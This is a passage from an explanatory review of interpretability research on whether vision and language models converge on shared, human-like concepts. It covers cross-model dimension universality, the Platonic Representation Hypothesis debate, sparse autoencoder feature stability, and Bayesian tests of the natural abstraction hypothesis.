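They then paired the 50 dimensions of one model one-to-one with the 50 of another, choosing the pairing with the highest total. Without the one-to-one rule, a single vague dimension could count as the match for several others.

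A dimension's universality score is its average match across the other 161 models, corrected for chance. The correction is needed because columns without negative numbers overlap somewhat even when they are unrelated. If we shuffle the second model's scores among the four photographs, the squared cosine still averages 0.33. Mahner and colleagues estimated this chance level by shuffling the photographs and rescaled the scores so that 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match in every model.

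The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54. Independent runs on the same model matched each other at a median of only 0.84, so that is a more realistic maximum than 1. The highest-scoring dimension reached 64% of it. Because each score is an average across models, a score of about 0.5 could mean that a dimension matched perfectly in half of the models and not at all in the rest, or that it matched moderately well in all of them.

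The scores don't depend much on which models or photographs were used. When Mahner and colleagues used random subsets of 32 models, the ranking barely changed (a correlation of 0.97). With ObjectNet, a set of photographs of cluttered scenes, the ranking of models correlated at 0.81 with the original. Untrained networks scored near zero, so the agreement comes from training.

### What the shared dimensions contain

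Mahner and colleagues chose 1,059 representative dimensions and showed online raters the 64 photographs that scored highest on each. The raters decided whether the photographs had in common an object or concept ("semantic"), a visual appearance ("visual"), both, or neither. They labelled 78% of the least shared dimensions "neither", compared with 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% were semantic or both. The proportion of purely visual dimensions was about the same at every level of sharing.

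The raters didn't agree closely (a typical rater gave the majority's answer 67% of the time), but a measure that doesn't use raters supports the same conclusion. In the most shared tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation in scores was between kinds of object, as we would expect of a dimension that separates animals from tools. In the least shared tenth, about 71% was between photographs of the same kind of object, which might differ in colour or viewpoint.

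A dimension's importance to a model has almost no relation to its universality. Mahner and colleagues measured importance by removing each dimension and checking how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the model's similarity table. The correlation between importance and universality was 0.01 across all dimensions. The dimensions that people can't interpret therefore do as much as the shared ones to determine which photographs a model represents as similar. A person who understood only the shared dimensions would miss a lot of what determines similarity in a particular model.

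The more shared dimensions are closer to human judgments than the less shared ones. Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions into a more shared half and a less shared half, and used each half to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. Predictions from the more shared half were right 42% of the time and those from the less shared half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. Du and colleagues' data on the same set of objects suggest that no method could do much better than 67%, because people's choices are inconsistent. So the more shared half covers only about a quarter of the distance between guessing and that limit. Mahner and colleagues didn't fit any weights to human choices, and doing so would probably have raised both figures.

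Models with higher average universality also better predicted recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognizing objects. The correlation was 0.74. Macaques have no words for the objects, so human vocabulary can't explain the monkeys' side of the match. But their visual system is closely related to ours, so they are a poor stand-in for a very different kind of mind.

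### What the models had in common

Models may share dimensions because they learned about the same visual world, which is the natural explanation, or because people built them in similar ways. To distinguish between these explanations, Mahner and colleagues compared groups of models that differed in one respect, such as design or training data.

Design made no significant difference to universality among 64 networks trained to classify the same ImageNet photographs. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted its universality. Seven versions of CLIP trained on different web collections differed less from each other than seven randomly chosen models would. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality, and that it probably reflects a general property of learned visual representations.

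The training task seems to matter more than this conclusion suggests. One group of networks shared a design and a set of photographs, but each learned a different visual task. The type of task explained about 60% of the variation in their universality, which was highest for object classification and lowest for removing noise from pictures. Average universality for each type of task was between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the whole collection. In a separate comparison of four networks, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, and those trained on varied objects scored just over 0.1.

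Some of the comparisons were also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. For example, ten networks were trained on ImageNet without labels, some by a contrastive method, in which a network learns to tell matching views from non-matching ones. The contrastive networks scored 1.76 standard deviations higher than the others, but with so few networks the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

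These results fit the narrower conclusion that networks converge when they are trained on varied pictures for a task that requires telling objects apart. People want networks that can do this, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection favours systems suited to tasks people find useful. They also acknowledge that everyday objects are a limited sample of what a network could represent. The photographs were sorted into human categories before any model processed them, with 12 pictures of each kind of object. This favours dimensions that follow those categories over ones that would show up only in, say, satellite images or microscope slides.

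### Visual in one study, semantic in another

Two years earlier, *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) found that visual properties dominate in networks while meaning dominates in people, which seems to be the opposite conclusion.

They compared people with VGG-16 by computing the network's answers to the odd-one-out task. For each set of three pictures, they measured the similarity of each pair by taking the dot product of the network's activation vectors. The picture outside the most similar pair was the odd one out. If a cat and a dog score 8, a dog and a car 3, and a cat and a car 2, the car is the odd one out. Varying the third picture shows which similarities matter in different contexts. A cat is grouped with a dog when the third picture is a car, but might be grouped with a lion when the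 third picture is a lion.

They generated 20 million such choices for VGG-16 and took the human choices from the collection that Du and colleagues also used. They estimated non-negative dimensions from each set and got 70 for the network and 68 for people. Two experts rated most of the human dimensions as semantic, such as being related to food. VGG-16 also had some semantic dimensions, but it had many more for properties like "round", "green" and "stringy", or for mixtures such as "green and organic". Four other networks showed the same pattern.

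Mahner and colleagues concluded that the network's dimensions only approximate human ones. Many of the dimensions looked human at first, and when the researchers generated new pictures to score as high as possible on a dimension, the pictures usually fitted the label that people had given it. But they found substantial differences when they compared the network's dimensions directly with the human ones.

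The two studies are compatible because the 2024 study describes the overall mix of dimensions in a network, while the 2026 study describes which dimensions reappear in other networks. A network could have mostly visual dimensions but share mainly its semantic ones with other networks.

The studies also seem to conflict partly because they treat mixed dimensions differently. The 2024 study contrasts the network's many visual and mixed dimensions with the human preference for semantic ones, while the 2026 study adds mixed dimensions to semantic ones to reach its figure of 80%. A mixed dimension such as one for green vegetables therefore counts towards visual dominance in the 2024 study and towards conceptual content in the 2026 study.

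The studies' figures for dimensions that people couldn't interpret are harder to reconcile. Experts in the 2024 study found only about 9% of VGG-16's dimensions unclear, while raters in the 2026 study found no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions. The earlier method kept only dimensions that reappeared when the researchers repeated the fitting, which may have removed the most confusing ones. Experts may also be better than online raters at spotting a subtle visual pattern. If so, the 78% includes some dimensions that people could learn to recognize.

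### Do vision and language models converge too?

All of these models process pictures. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that vision and language models are also converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

Their main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with captions. A vision model processes the picture and a language model processes the caption. For each item, we find its ten nearest neighbours according to each model and count how many appear on both lists:

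neighbour overlap = (number of shared neighbours) / 10, averaged over all items

The overlap is high if the vision model places a picture of a heron near pictures of storks and egrets, and the language model places its caption near their captions. Huh and colleagues found that better-performing language models overlapped more with vision models. The overlap is still modest. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, a small language model, it is 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

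Four papers from 2026 dispute what this evidence shows on three points: whether models agree on the overall arrangement of items, how finely they agree on which items are neighbours, and whether they agree on the distances between items.

#### The overall arrangement

Neighbour overlap compares only each item's nearest few neighbours. Researchers often use centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the whole arrangement. For each model, they make a table of similarities between all pairs of items and subtract the averages. They then treat each table as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine between the two lists, which is 1 if the arrangements are identical.

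*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that CKA tends to rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Larger models use longer vectors, and with only about a thousand items, two sets of long random vectors look somewhat similar by chance. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the highest score among all pairs of layers, so having more pairs to choose from raises the score expected by chance.

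Gröger and colleagues' correction starts by shuffling the captions, so that each picture has the wrong one, and recomputing the best match many times. The score that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time becomes the threshold τ. The corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

If a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, the raw score rises but the corrected score falls from 0.22 to 0.20. Across 204 pairs of models, correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's performance from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between neighbour overlap and performance stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but found little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement.

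In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove a real trend. Chance similarity is highest in layers whose vectors spread out in many directions, and one such layer can set the threshold for the whole model. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.10, and another scores 0.35 with a chance level of 0.30. The best match is 0.50, but the second pair raises the threshold to about 0.30, so the corrected score is about 0.29. With the first pair alone, it would be 0.44.

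Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models, using the best pair of layers.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The correction probably goes too far for LLaMA, since it seems unlikely that LLaMA models become much less like vision models as they grow. However, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, so their correlations are crude. When Shi and colleagues chose a middle or final layer in advance, the trend kept its direction after correction in all four families. They conclude that convergence on the overall arrangement remains an open question.

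Their other results make it hard to be confident in either answer, because a technical choice unrelated to what the models know can reverse the result. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme values and scaled every vector to the same length before comparing them. When Shi and colleagues scaled the vectors without limiting extreme values, the BLOOMZ trend for CKA in the middle layers went from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend for neighbour overlap, supposedly the more robust measure, went from 0.84 to −0.92.

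#### How fine the agreement is

With only 1,024 items, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. A photograph of a car might have any other vehicle as its nearest neighbour because the set contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (April 2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues tested whether the agreement would hold with more items. With 15 million, the overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their overlap.

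One of their illustrations shows how this can happen. In the larger collection, the vision model finds a car photographed in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same car model. People understand both kinds of similarity, so two models can disagree without either departing from human concepts.

The overlap falls partly because the measure always uses ten neighbours, whatever the size of the collection. Ten items are about 1% of a collection of 1,024 but a far smaller share of 15 million, so matching them is harder. When Koepke and colleagues used the nearest 1% of items each time, the overlap stayed stable, and Shi and colleagues confirmed this with a different set of images. The two groups therefore agree on the facts but dispute whether broad agreement between models is enough to count as convergence. Koepke and colleagues think it isn't, because a shared representation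 should also match in its details.

Missing information in the captions explains some of the gap. Longer captions brought the vision and language models closer together, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

Koepke and colleagues describe vision and language models as sharing broad categories, with each type of model arranging the details within them in its own way. Their ImageNet measurements support this less clearly. They ranked pairs of pictures by distance in each model and correlated the rankings. For pictures within one category, the agreement between vision and language models was 77% to 85% of the agreement between two vision models. For the average positions of whole categories, it was about 84%. On this test, then, the details within a category match about as well as the categories do, relative to how well two vision models agree.

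#### Links and distances

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues objected that the earlier comparison had changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and records only which items are related, while CKA covers all items and depends on the distances between them. They wanted a measure that covers all items but ignores distance.

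To compare models, You and colleagues used the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the items with the shortest possible total length of links. If two models produce many of the same links, they agree about the collection's overall structure. This agreement increased with model size and remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction, so You and colleagues concluded that convergence isn't only local.

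Shi and colleagues replied that every such tree must include the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Those links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one. The other links also matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues did not establish that these matches increase with model size. The tree therefore provides little evidence of convergence across the whole collection.

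You and colleagues also measured agreement on distance. They gave each shared link a weight of

w = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models, after adjusting for overall scale, and a smaller τ is stricter. (This τ is unrelated to the threshold above.) If the lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight at τ = 1, 39% at 0.1 and almost nothing at 0.01. The actual scores fell in a similar way. Neighbour overlap kept 86% of its original value at τ = 1, 39% at 0.1 and 6% at 0.01, and the trend with model size weakened too. Vision and language models therefore often agree that two items are related but not on exactly how closely.

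The models differ in which pairs are further apart, not just in how they scale the distances. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting the order-preserving curve that best converts one model's distances into the other's. Allowing any rising curve, instead of only a straight line, explained at most about another 0.1% of the typical difference.

Wentworth's convergence claim may not require agreement on distances, since two minds could both have the concept "bird" while placing herons at different distances from storks. The Platonic dispute is also weak evidence about individual concepts, because all of its measures compare how models arrange items, and none identifies a unit that both models use.

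### Two dictionaries of the same model

Sparse autoencoders do identify individual units, and far more of them than the 50 dimensions per model in the 162-model study. Before comparing features between two models, we need to know whether the method finds the same features when run twice on one model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only their random initial weights.

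Each feature has one direction that determines when it activates and another that it adds when rebuilding the vector. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of the two dictionaries one to one and counted a feature as shared if both its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same partner. By this measure, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared in Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% of about 131,000 were shared in Llama 3 8B. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in no other run.

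The unshared features were less interpretable on average, but many could still be interpreted. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. The first feature is easy to describe in human terms, but a second run did not produce it. So a model may represent a human concept even if a dictionary has no feature for it.

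Dictionary size also changes the features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for GPT-2. The larger dictionary had 657 features with no close match in the smaller one, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so it had missed information.

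Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. If pictures contain three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can have six features and use two for each picture, such as "blue" and "square". A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one for each picture. Training favours these combined features for the same reason that it favours absorption. Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the entries of a large dictionary and found that many of them break down into simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into features for science, famous people, German things, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E.

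Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives the model's true units. The number of features that match human concepts therefore depends on the size of the dictionary. This doesn't make the features less human, because people have words for both "Einstein" and "scientist".

### Why the overlap varies so much

Later studies report very different figures. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a typical feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. They required only one of the two directions to match, and their dictionaries were smaller, with about 16,000 features. Paulo and Belrose had already found that smaller dictionaries overlap more.

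The average hides a split. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. The stable features tended to represent phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings, while the unstable ones more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing stable features also did much more damage to the model's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. (Gerasimov and colleagues removed more of the unstable features because those are active less often.)

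By contrast, Mahner and colleagues found that unshared dimensions mattered as much as shared ones. The two results concern different kinds of disagreement. If a feature disappears when we retrain the autoencoder, the change comes from the autoencoder, since the language model is the same. A dimension missing from other vision models can be a real difference between the models, although some of the mismatch also comes from the method.

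Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features rarely reappear individually but together cover much the same region of the activations in every run, so they are not simply noise. Two people could describe positions in the same room with two sets of three axes, tilted so that no axis in one set is close to any axis in the other. If the unstable features are like these axes, the model does represent something consistent there, but there is no stable answer to which human word fits a particular feature.

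Too little training data also reduces the overlap. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference version trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With 5 million tokens, only 2% of the features closely matched the reference, and with 50 million, 29% did. Yet even the autoencoder trained on the least data rebuilt the activations almost as well as the reference did. Autoencoders can therefore reproduce a model's activations about equally well while dividing them into different features. More data won't solve the whole problem, since Paulo and Belrose still found incomplete overlap after using 8 billion tokens for Pythia.

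*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that fewer than half of a dictionary's features often survive a change in the random starting point, although broader groups of related features may be more consistent. This limits what we can infer from comparing dictionaries across models. If two dictionaries trained on Llama share only 30% of their features, a 30% overlap between Llama and another model would not be evidence that the models differ. Mahner and colleagues addressed the same problem by comparing their scores with the 0.84 that independent runs on one model achieved.

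*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one dictionary for several vision models at once, so there are no separate dictionaries to match. The features it finds for one model's activations have to reconstruct the activations of all the others. This makes it easy to see how a feature behaves in each model. But the training rewards features that work for every model, so the shared features are partly a result of the design. To measure convergence this way, we would need to compare the shared dictionary's reconstruction error on each model with that of a dictionary trained on that model alone.

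## How much does a match or a mismatch count for or against the hypothesis?

A match between a network's units and human ones supports the natural abstraction hypothesis only if the match would have been less likely had the hypothesis been false. For any rival explanation,

odds after a match = odds before × P(match | natural abstractions) / P(match | rival)

If the two probabilities are about equal, the match tells us almost nothing, however good it looks.

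One rival is inheritance. People choose what to photograph, write the captions and sort the results, so a network can pick up human categories from its training data whether or not those categories are natural. Another rival is the discovery method, which may return human-looking parts from almost any network. (Human categories could themselves be natural, of course. But a network that copied them from us isn't a second mind that arrived at them independently.)

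A match is stronger evidence for natural abstractions if nobody selected the data, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose natural abstractions and inheritance start at even odds, and a match has probability 0.8 under natural abstractions. If people selected and labelled the data, a match might have probability 0.7 under inheritance, so seeing one raises the probability of natural abstractions from 0.5 to only 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 0.53. If nobody selected the data, a match might have probability 0.2 under inheritance, and seeing one raises the probability of natural abstractions to 0.80.

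| Illustrative belief in natural abstractions, starting from 0.50 | After a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| People selected and labelled the data | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Nobody selected the data | 0.80 | 0.20 |

About ten independent matches on human-selected data would count as much as one match on unselected data. The published matches for bird parts are far from independent, since they come from the same photographs and several of the systems use a version of DINO.

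### Matches that come from the method

Human choices built into part-finding systems can create a match, and so can the method used to compare models with people. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) examined a common procedure in which researchers adjust each model's vectors to fit human judgments, then credit the model that best predicts new judgments. To test the procedure on a problem with a known answer, they fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices, used one fitted model to generate artificial choices, and refitted all 20 to those. The model that generated the choices should have predicted new ones best, but it did so less than 80% of the time, even with millions of choices.

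That is far better than the 5% guessing would give, but the adjustment evidently makes different models look alike, so a good fit after adjustment is weak evidence that a model resembled people beforehand. The translation theorem allows any function, however complicated, from one mind's latent to another's, but an experiment that allowed any function would find matches nearly everywhere.

Comparisons without any fitting can mislead too. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to detect a simple feature and a complicated one. It detected both perfectly on new inputs, yet the simple feature explained over half of the variation in the layer before the output and the complicated one only about 5%. On a standard similarity measure, a network that computed both features scored as very similar to one that computed only the simple feature.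 Networks trained on the same complicated features could even score as less similar to each other than to networks trained on simple features. Two systems can therefore seem to match because they share whatever is easiest to learn, or seem to differ while computing the same thing.

### Untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing from people or the world. If its parts match a human taxonomy as well as a trained network's parts do, learned concepts can't be the reason for the match.

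Some popular evidence fails this control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia language models of many sizes and to versions with random weights. In many settings, features from the trained and random models scored similarly on how well a language model could explain them. This can happen because a random network still turns the same word into similar vectors, so a feature can respond reliably to one word without the network having learned anything about it.

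*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that randomly initialized language models have higher CKA with each other than trained ones do, and concludes that much of the observed convergence comes from the models' design. Since CKA can be high by chance when vectors have many dimensions, this result may reflect a flaw in CKA more than a fact about the models. The trained models were also much more similar before they reached an answer (0.875) than after (0.274), so the similarity is mostly in how they encode the input.

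*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models that read text from left to right had higher CKA with each other than with the encoder of FLAN-T5, which reads in both directions. Neighbour overlap, however, didn't separate the two designs. The paper tentatively attributes most of the convergence to shared statistics in the training data.

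The 162-model study is stronger on this point because its untrained networks scored near zero. But one of its results could still be explained by inheritance from humans. Mahner and colleagues examined nine models that had received extra training on human similarity judgments, and eight had become more like other models as well as more like people. Human judgments may contain information about the world that every good model needs, or the other models may already have had a lot of human influence in common.

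### Changing the data

If matches come from the structure of the world, they should persist when people have less influence over the training data. Varying the amount of data is a poor test of this. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compared 435 pairs of models and found that a pair tended to be more similar when its less-trained model had been trained on more text and images. The paper attributes this to objects having the same attributes everywhere and more data reducing the noise. But we would expect the same trend if models inherited their categories from people, because more web text also contains more human categories.

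The kind of training data is more informative. In the 162-model study, networks trained only on faces or for narrow tasks shared fewer dimensions with other models. This fits either explanation, because narrow data leave out much of the world as well as many human categories.

Artificial data can remove human categories altogether. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step every process emitted a symbol, and the combination became one of 432 arbitrary tokens, so no token showed that it was made from five symbols. A transformer then learned to predict the next token. Each process takes two numbers to track, so tracking all five separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking them jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. During training, the number of dimensions needed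 to hold 95% of the variation in the activations fell to about ten. A larger network with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results.

The transformer therefore found the real parts of its small world without any human labels. But Shai and colleagues also made the processes depend on each other, so that tracking them separately lost information. The networks still started with separate parts and only gradually added dimensions. Another rival explanation, then, is that transformers may share a decomposition because they are biased toward separate parts, even where the world doesn't quite have them. A defender of natural abstractions could accept this bias as a cause of convergence, but would then need to show that very different learners have it too.

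### Eight classes instead of a thousand

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier finding that training data and objectives strongly predict how closely vision models resemble people, while design and size hardly matter. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (May 2026), Mehta and Bonner varied only the objective.

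They took a pretrained network's vectors for about 1.26 million ImageNet pictures and found the direction along which these varied most. Splitting the vectors at the median along that direction gave two classes. Splitting them along the next direction as well gave four, and so on up to 64. They then trained new networks from random weights to predict these classes. A label chosen from eight classes carries at most 3 bits, compared with about 10 for ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes.

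To compare a network with a brain, Mehta and Bonner measured how differently each responded to the two pictures in every pair, then correlated the two sets of differences. The brain data came from scans of eight people and electrodes in two macaques. They compared networks with a summary of people's odd-one-out choices in the same way, and used separate pictures or objects to choose which layer to report.

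Networks trained on as few as eight classes were at least as similar to high-level visual areas in people and macaques as the 1,000-class network was. They matched human choices much better than the 1,000-class network did. The eight-class network based on CLIP beat the 1,000-class network for 82% of objects. It also scored higher than every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP itself and DINOv3, though Mehta and Bonner didn't test those differences statistically. Even with 10,000 training pictures, networks trained on coarse classes came closer to human choices than the 1,000-class network did with a million. Three newer network designs showed the same overall pattern.

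The advantage for brain data depends somewhat on the measure. When the researchers reweighted each network's activations to predict the scans, networks trained on eight classes only approached the 1,000-class result, while those trained on 32 matched it. In early visual areas, training made little difference, and an untrained network best matched the macaques' primary visual cortex.

Mehta and Bonner also tried other ways of making the classes. Networks trained on classes based on raw pixels were less similar to high-level visual areas than an untrained network was, so the kind of coarse division matters. Networks trained on WordNet classes did better than the 1,000-class network on human choices once there were ten classes, but they did better on the brain scans only with 57. They also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor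 or outdoor. Networks trained on these did as well as the 1,000-class network on the brain scans and better on human choices.

All this counts against the simplest inheritance explanation, that networks resemble people because we train them on detailed human labels. Training on a thousand human categories produced less resemblance to people than training on eight broad classes, some of which were odd by human standards. CLIP's second cut, for example, had big cats at one end and fruit on branches at the other.

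The new network could still inherit human categories through its classes, however. CLIP learned from captions, and AlexNet, the other main source of classes, learned from ImageNet's labels. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that a 3-bit label limits what the new network learns about each picture but not how much knowledge went into drawing the class boundaries. The classes based on DINOv3 are better evidence because DINOv3 learned without labels. Training on these classes worked too, except that using only two or four gave no significant advantage on human choices. But every network learned from ImageNet pictures, which people had collected to illustrate human categories.

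The human choices also favour coarsely trained networks. When three objects are chosen at random, the answer often depends on a broad division such as animals versus vehicles, which these networks learned to make. A network could do well on this without distinguishing a sparrow from a finch. The study is therefore decent evidence that networks can learn broad human categories from very little supervision, but it doesn't show whether they would learn parts such as "wing".

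### The same skull from two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that two networks can behave identically and still be organized very differently inside. Their examples come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation from a set of 15. Each picture was produced by a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. Mapping a neuron's activity across all positions also gives a picture, which shows everything the neuron does.

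The researchers took a bred network that draws a skull and rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a second network the same layers and random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two skulls look the same. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and lasts through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the layers before the output contain a patchwork without this symmetry. Changing one weight in the bred network can open the mouth or close an eye, while changing one in the trained network produces meaningless distortions. Networks that draw a butterfly and an apple gave similar results.

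Kumar and colleagues call the patchwork a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because several unconnected pieces represent one concept, and entangled because concepts that should be separate affect each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

One objection is that the trained network may contain tidy concepts along directions that don't line up with single neurons. Kumar and colleagues checked other directions in the activations and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network's skull image still broke up, while the bred network's image varied in meaningful ways. A simple rotation therefore probably doesn't explain the difference, though these tests can't rule out every more complicated way of reading the network.

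The experiment shows that identical outputs don't guarantee matching units. It doesn't contradict the translation theorem, because the networks learned only one picture. The width of the skull's mouth never varied in training, so there was no hidden variable for a network to recover. A fairer test would use many different skulls. Kumar and colleagues suggest this as future work, and they think enough examples might unify the concepts.

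The bred network is also a problematic standard, because people selected its ancestors for pictures they found interesting. That probably favoured networks whose small changes made sense to people. Its eyes and mouth may therefore also be inherited from people, through their taste rather than through labels.

The evidence is weaker for large models. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it lacked a single procedure for adding. GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues reply that the fracture may still be there but hidden by the training data. This could be true, but it means that correct answers can never count against their view, so they would need evidence from inside the model to support it.

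Three replies from 2026 suggest that the patchwork isn't inevitable. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) obtained tidier networks by gradient descent when they removed redundant neurons and chose the right number of layers. They changed one weight at a time, and a weight passed if a vision-language model judged that the picture still showed the same object. For the skull, 18% of weights passed in their best network, compared with 63% in the bred one, and for the butterfly the figures were 28% and 86%. Other ways of removing connections scored zero. A weight that did almost nothing would also pass, so the score is only a rough measure of whether a network has meaningful parts.

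Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress the activations of the first, and penalized the first when its activations were hard to compress. The first network still produced nearly the same butterfly, but its internal patterns were more regular. With a similar penalty, a transformer learning division modulo 97 typically needed about a twelfth as many training steps to solve problems it hadn't seen. If regular structure generally helps a network to generalize, that is a reason to expect different systems to find it, though in these experiments the researchers had to add a penalty to encourage it.

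In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained networks on part of a pattern and tested how much of the rest they forgot. Tidy networks forgot less when the new material suited their organization. More important here, they point out that the same data can usually be organized in several equally good ways. Between −1 and 1, for example, y = |x| is both a single V and one piece of a repeating triangle wave. A network that learned the V could easily vary its slope, while one that learned the wave might vary its frequency. The existence of several equally good organizations is a problem for the strong reading of the hypothesis but not for the weak one.

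### Four readings of a mismatch

A mismatch could mean that the extraction method failed. The best check is to run the method on a network in which researchers have planted a known concept. In the real network, they can train a probe to find the missing concept, remove what the probe found, and see whether the network's behaviour changes. If the behaviour changes, the method missed a concept that the network uses.

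A mismatch counts more against the hypothesis when the method rarely misses concepts that are present. Suppose, for illustration, that a concept is present in the network with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. A method that finds half of the concepts present, with no false positives, will produce a mismatch with probability 0.55 if the hypothesis is true and 0.85 if it is false. If we start out giving the hypothesis a probability of 0.5, a mismatch lowers it to 0.39. With a method that finds 95% of the concepts present, a mismatch lowers it to 0.17.

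A mismatch may also arise because one set of parts is finer than the other. To test this, we can merge the network's units to fit human parts on half of the pictures, then check whether the merged units fit on the other half. We need the second half because, with enough tiny units, we could reproduce any division of the first. We should also try merging human parts to fit the network's units. If either works, the mismatch rules out neither the strong reading nor the weak one.

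Different senses or goals could also explain a mismatch. If they do, the mismatch should shrink when we give the network the missing input, train it for another task, or show people only what the network received. Mehta and Bonner's experiment is a good example because they changed only the classes, and the network's similarity to people changed as a result. Such a result is compatible with the weak reading. It is also compatible with the strong reading if the network and people draw on the same set of concepts, but not if each goal produces concepts that cut across the others.

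If none of these explanations works, the network may have a different concept. We would then expect the unit to reappear in other networks, and removing it should harm predictions even when the network keeps everything that corresponds to a human concept. Ordinary activations may not be enough to establish this, because two representations can agree on everything we observe and disagree once we intervene (*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, 2025). Removal is therefore a better test than correlation. A confirmed case would count heavily against the strong reading, but the weak reading would still be tenable if such cases remained few.

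### Could the hypothesis fail?

A defender of the hypothesis can blame almost any mismatch on the tools, and often the tools really are at fault. But someone who excuses every mismatch this way can't then cite matches as evidence. If a mismatch is as likely under the hypothesis as under its rivals, so is a match, because the two probabilities add up to one.

Shai and colleagues show how to avoid this. They calculated the expected number of dimensions before training, so the results could have contradicted their view. Researchers could test a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis in a similar way.

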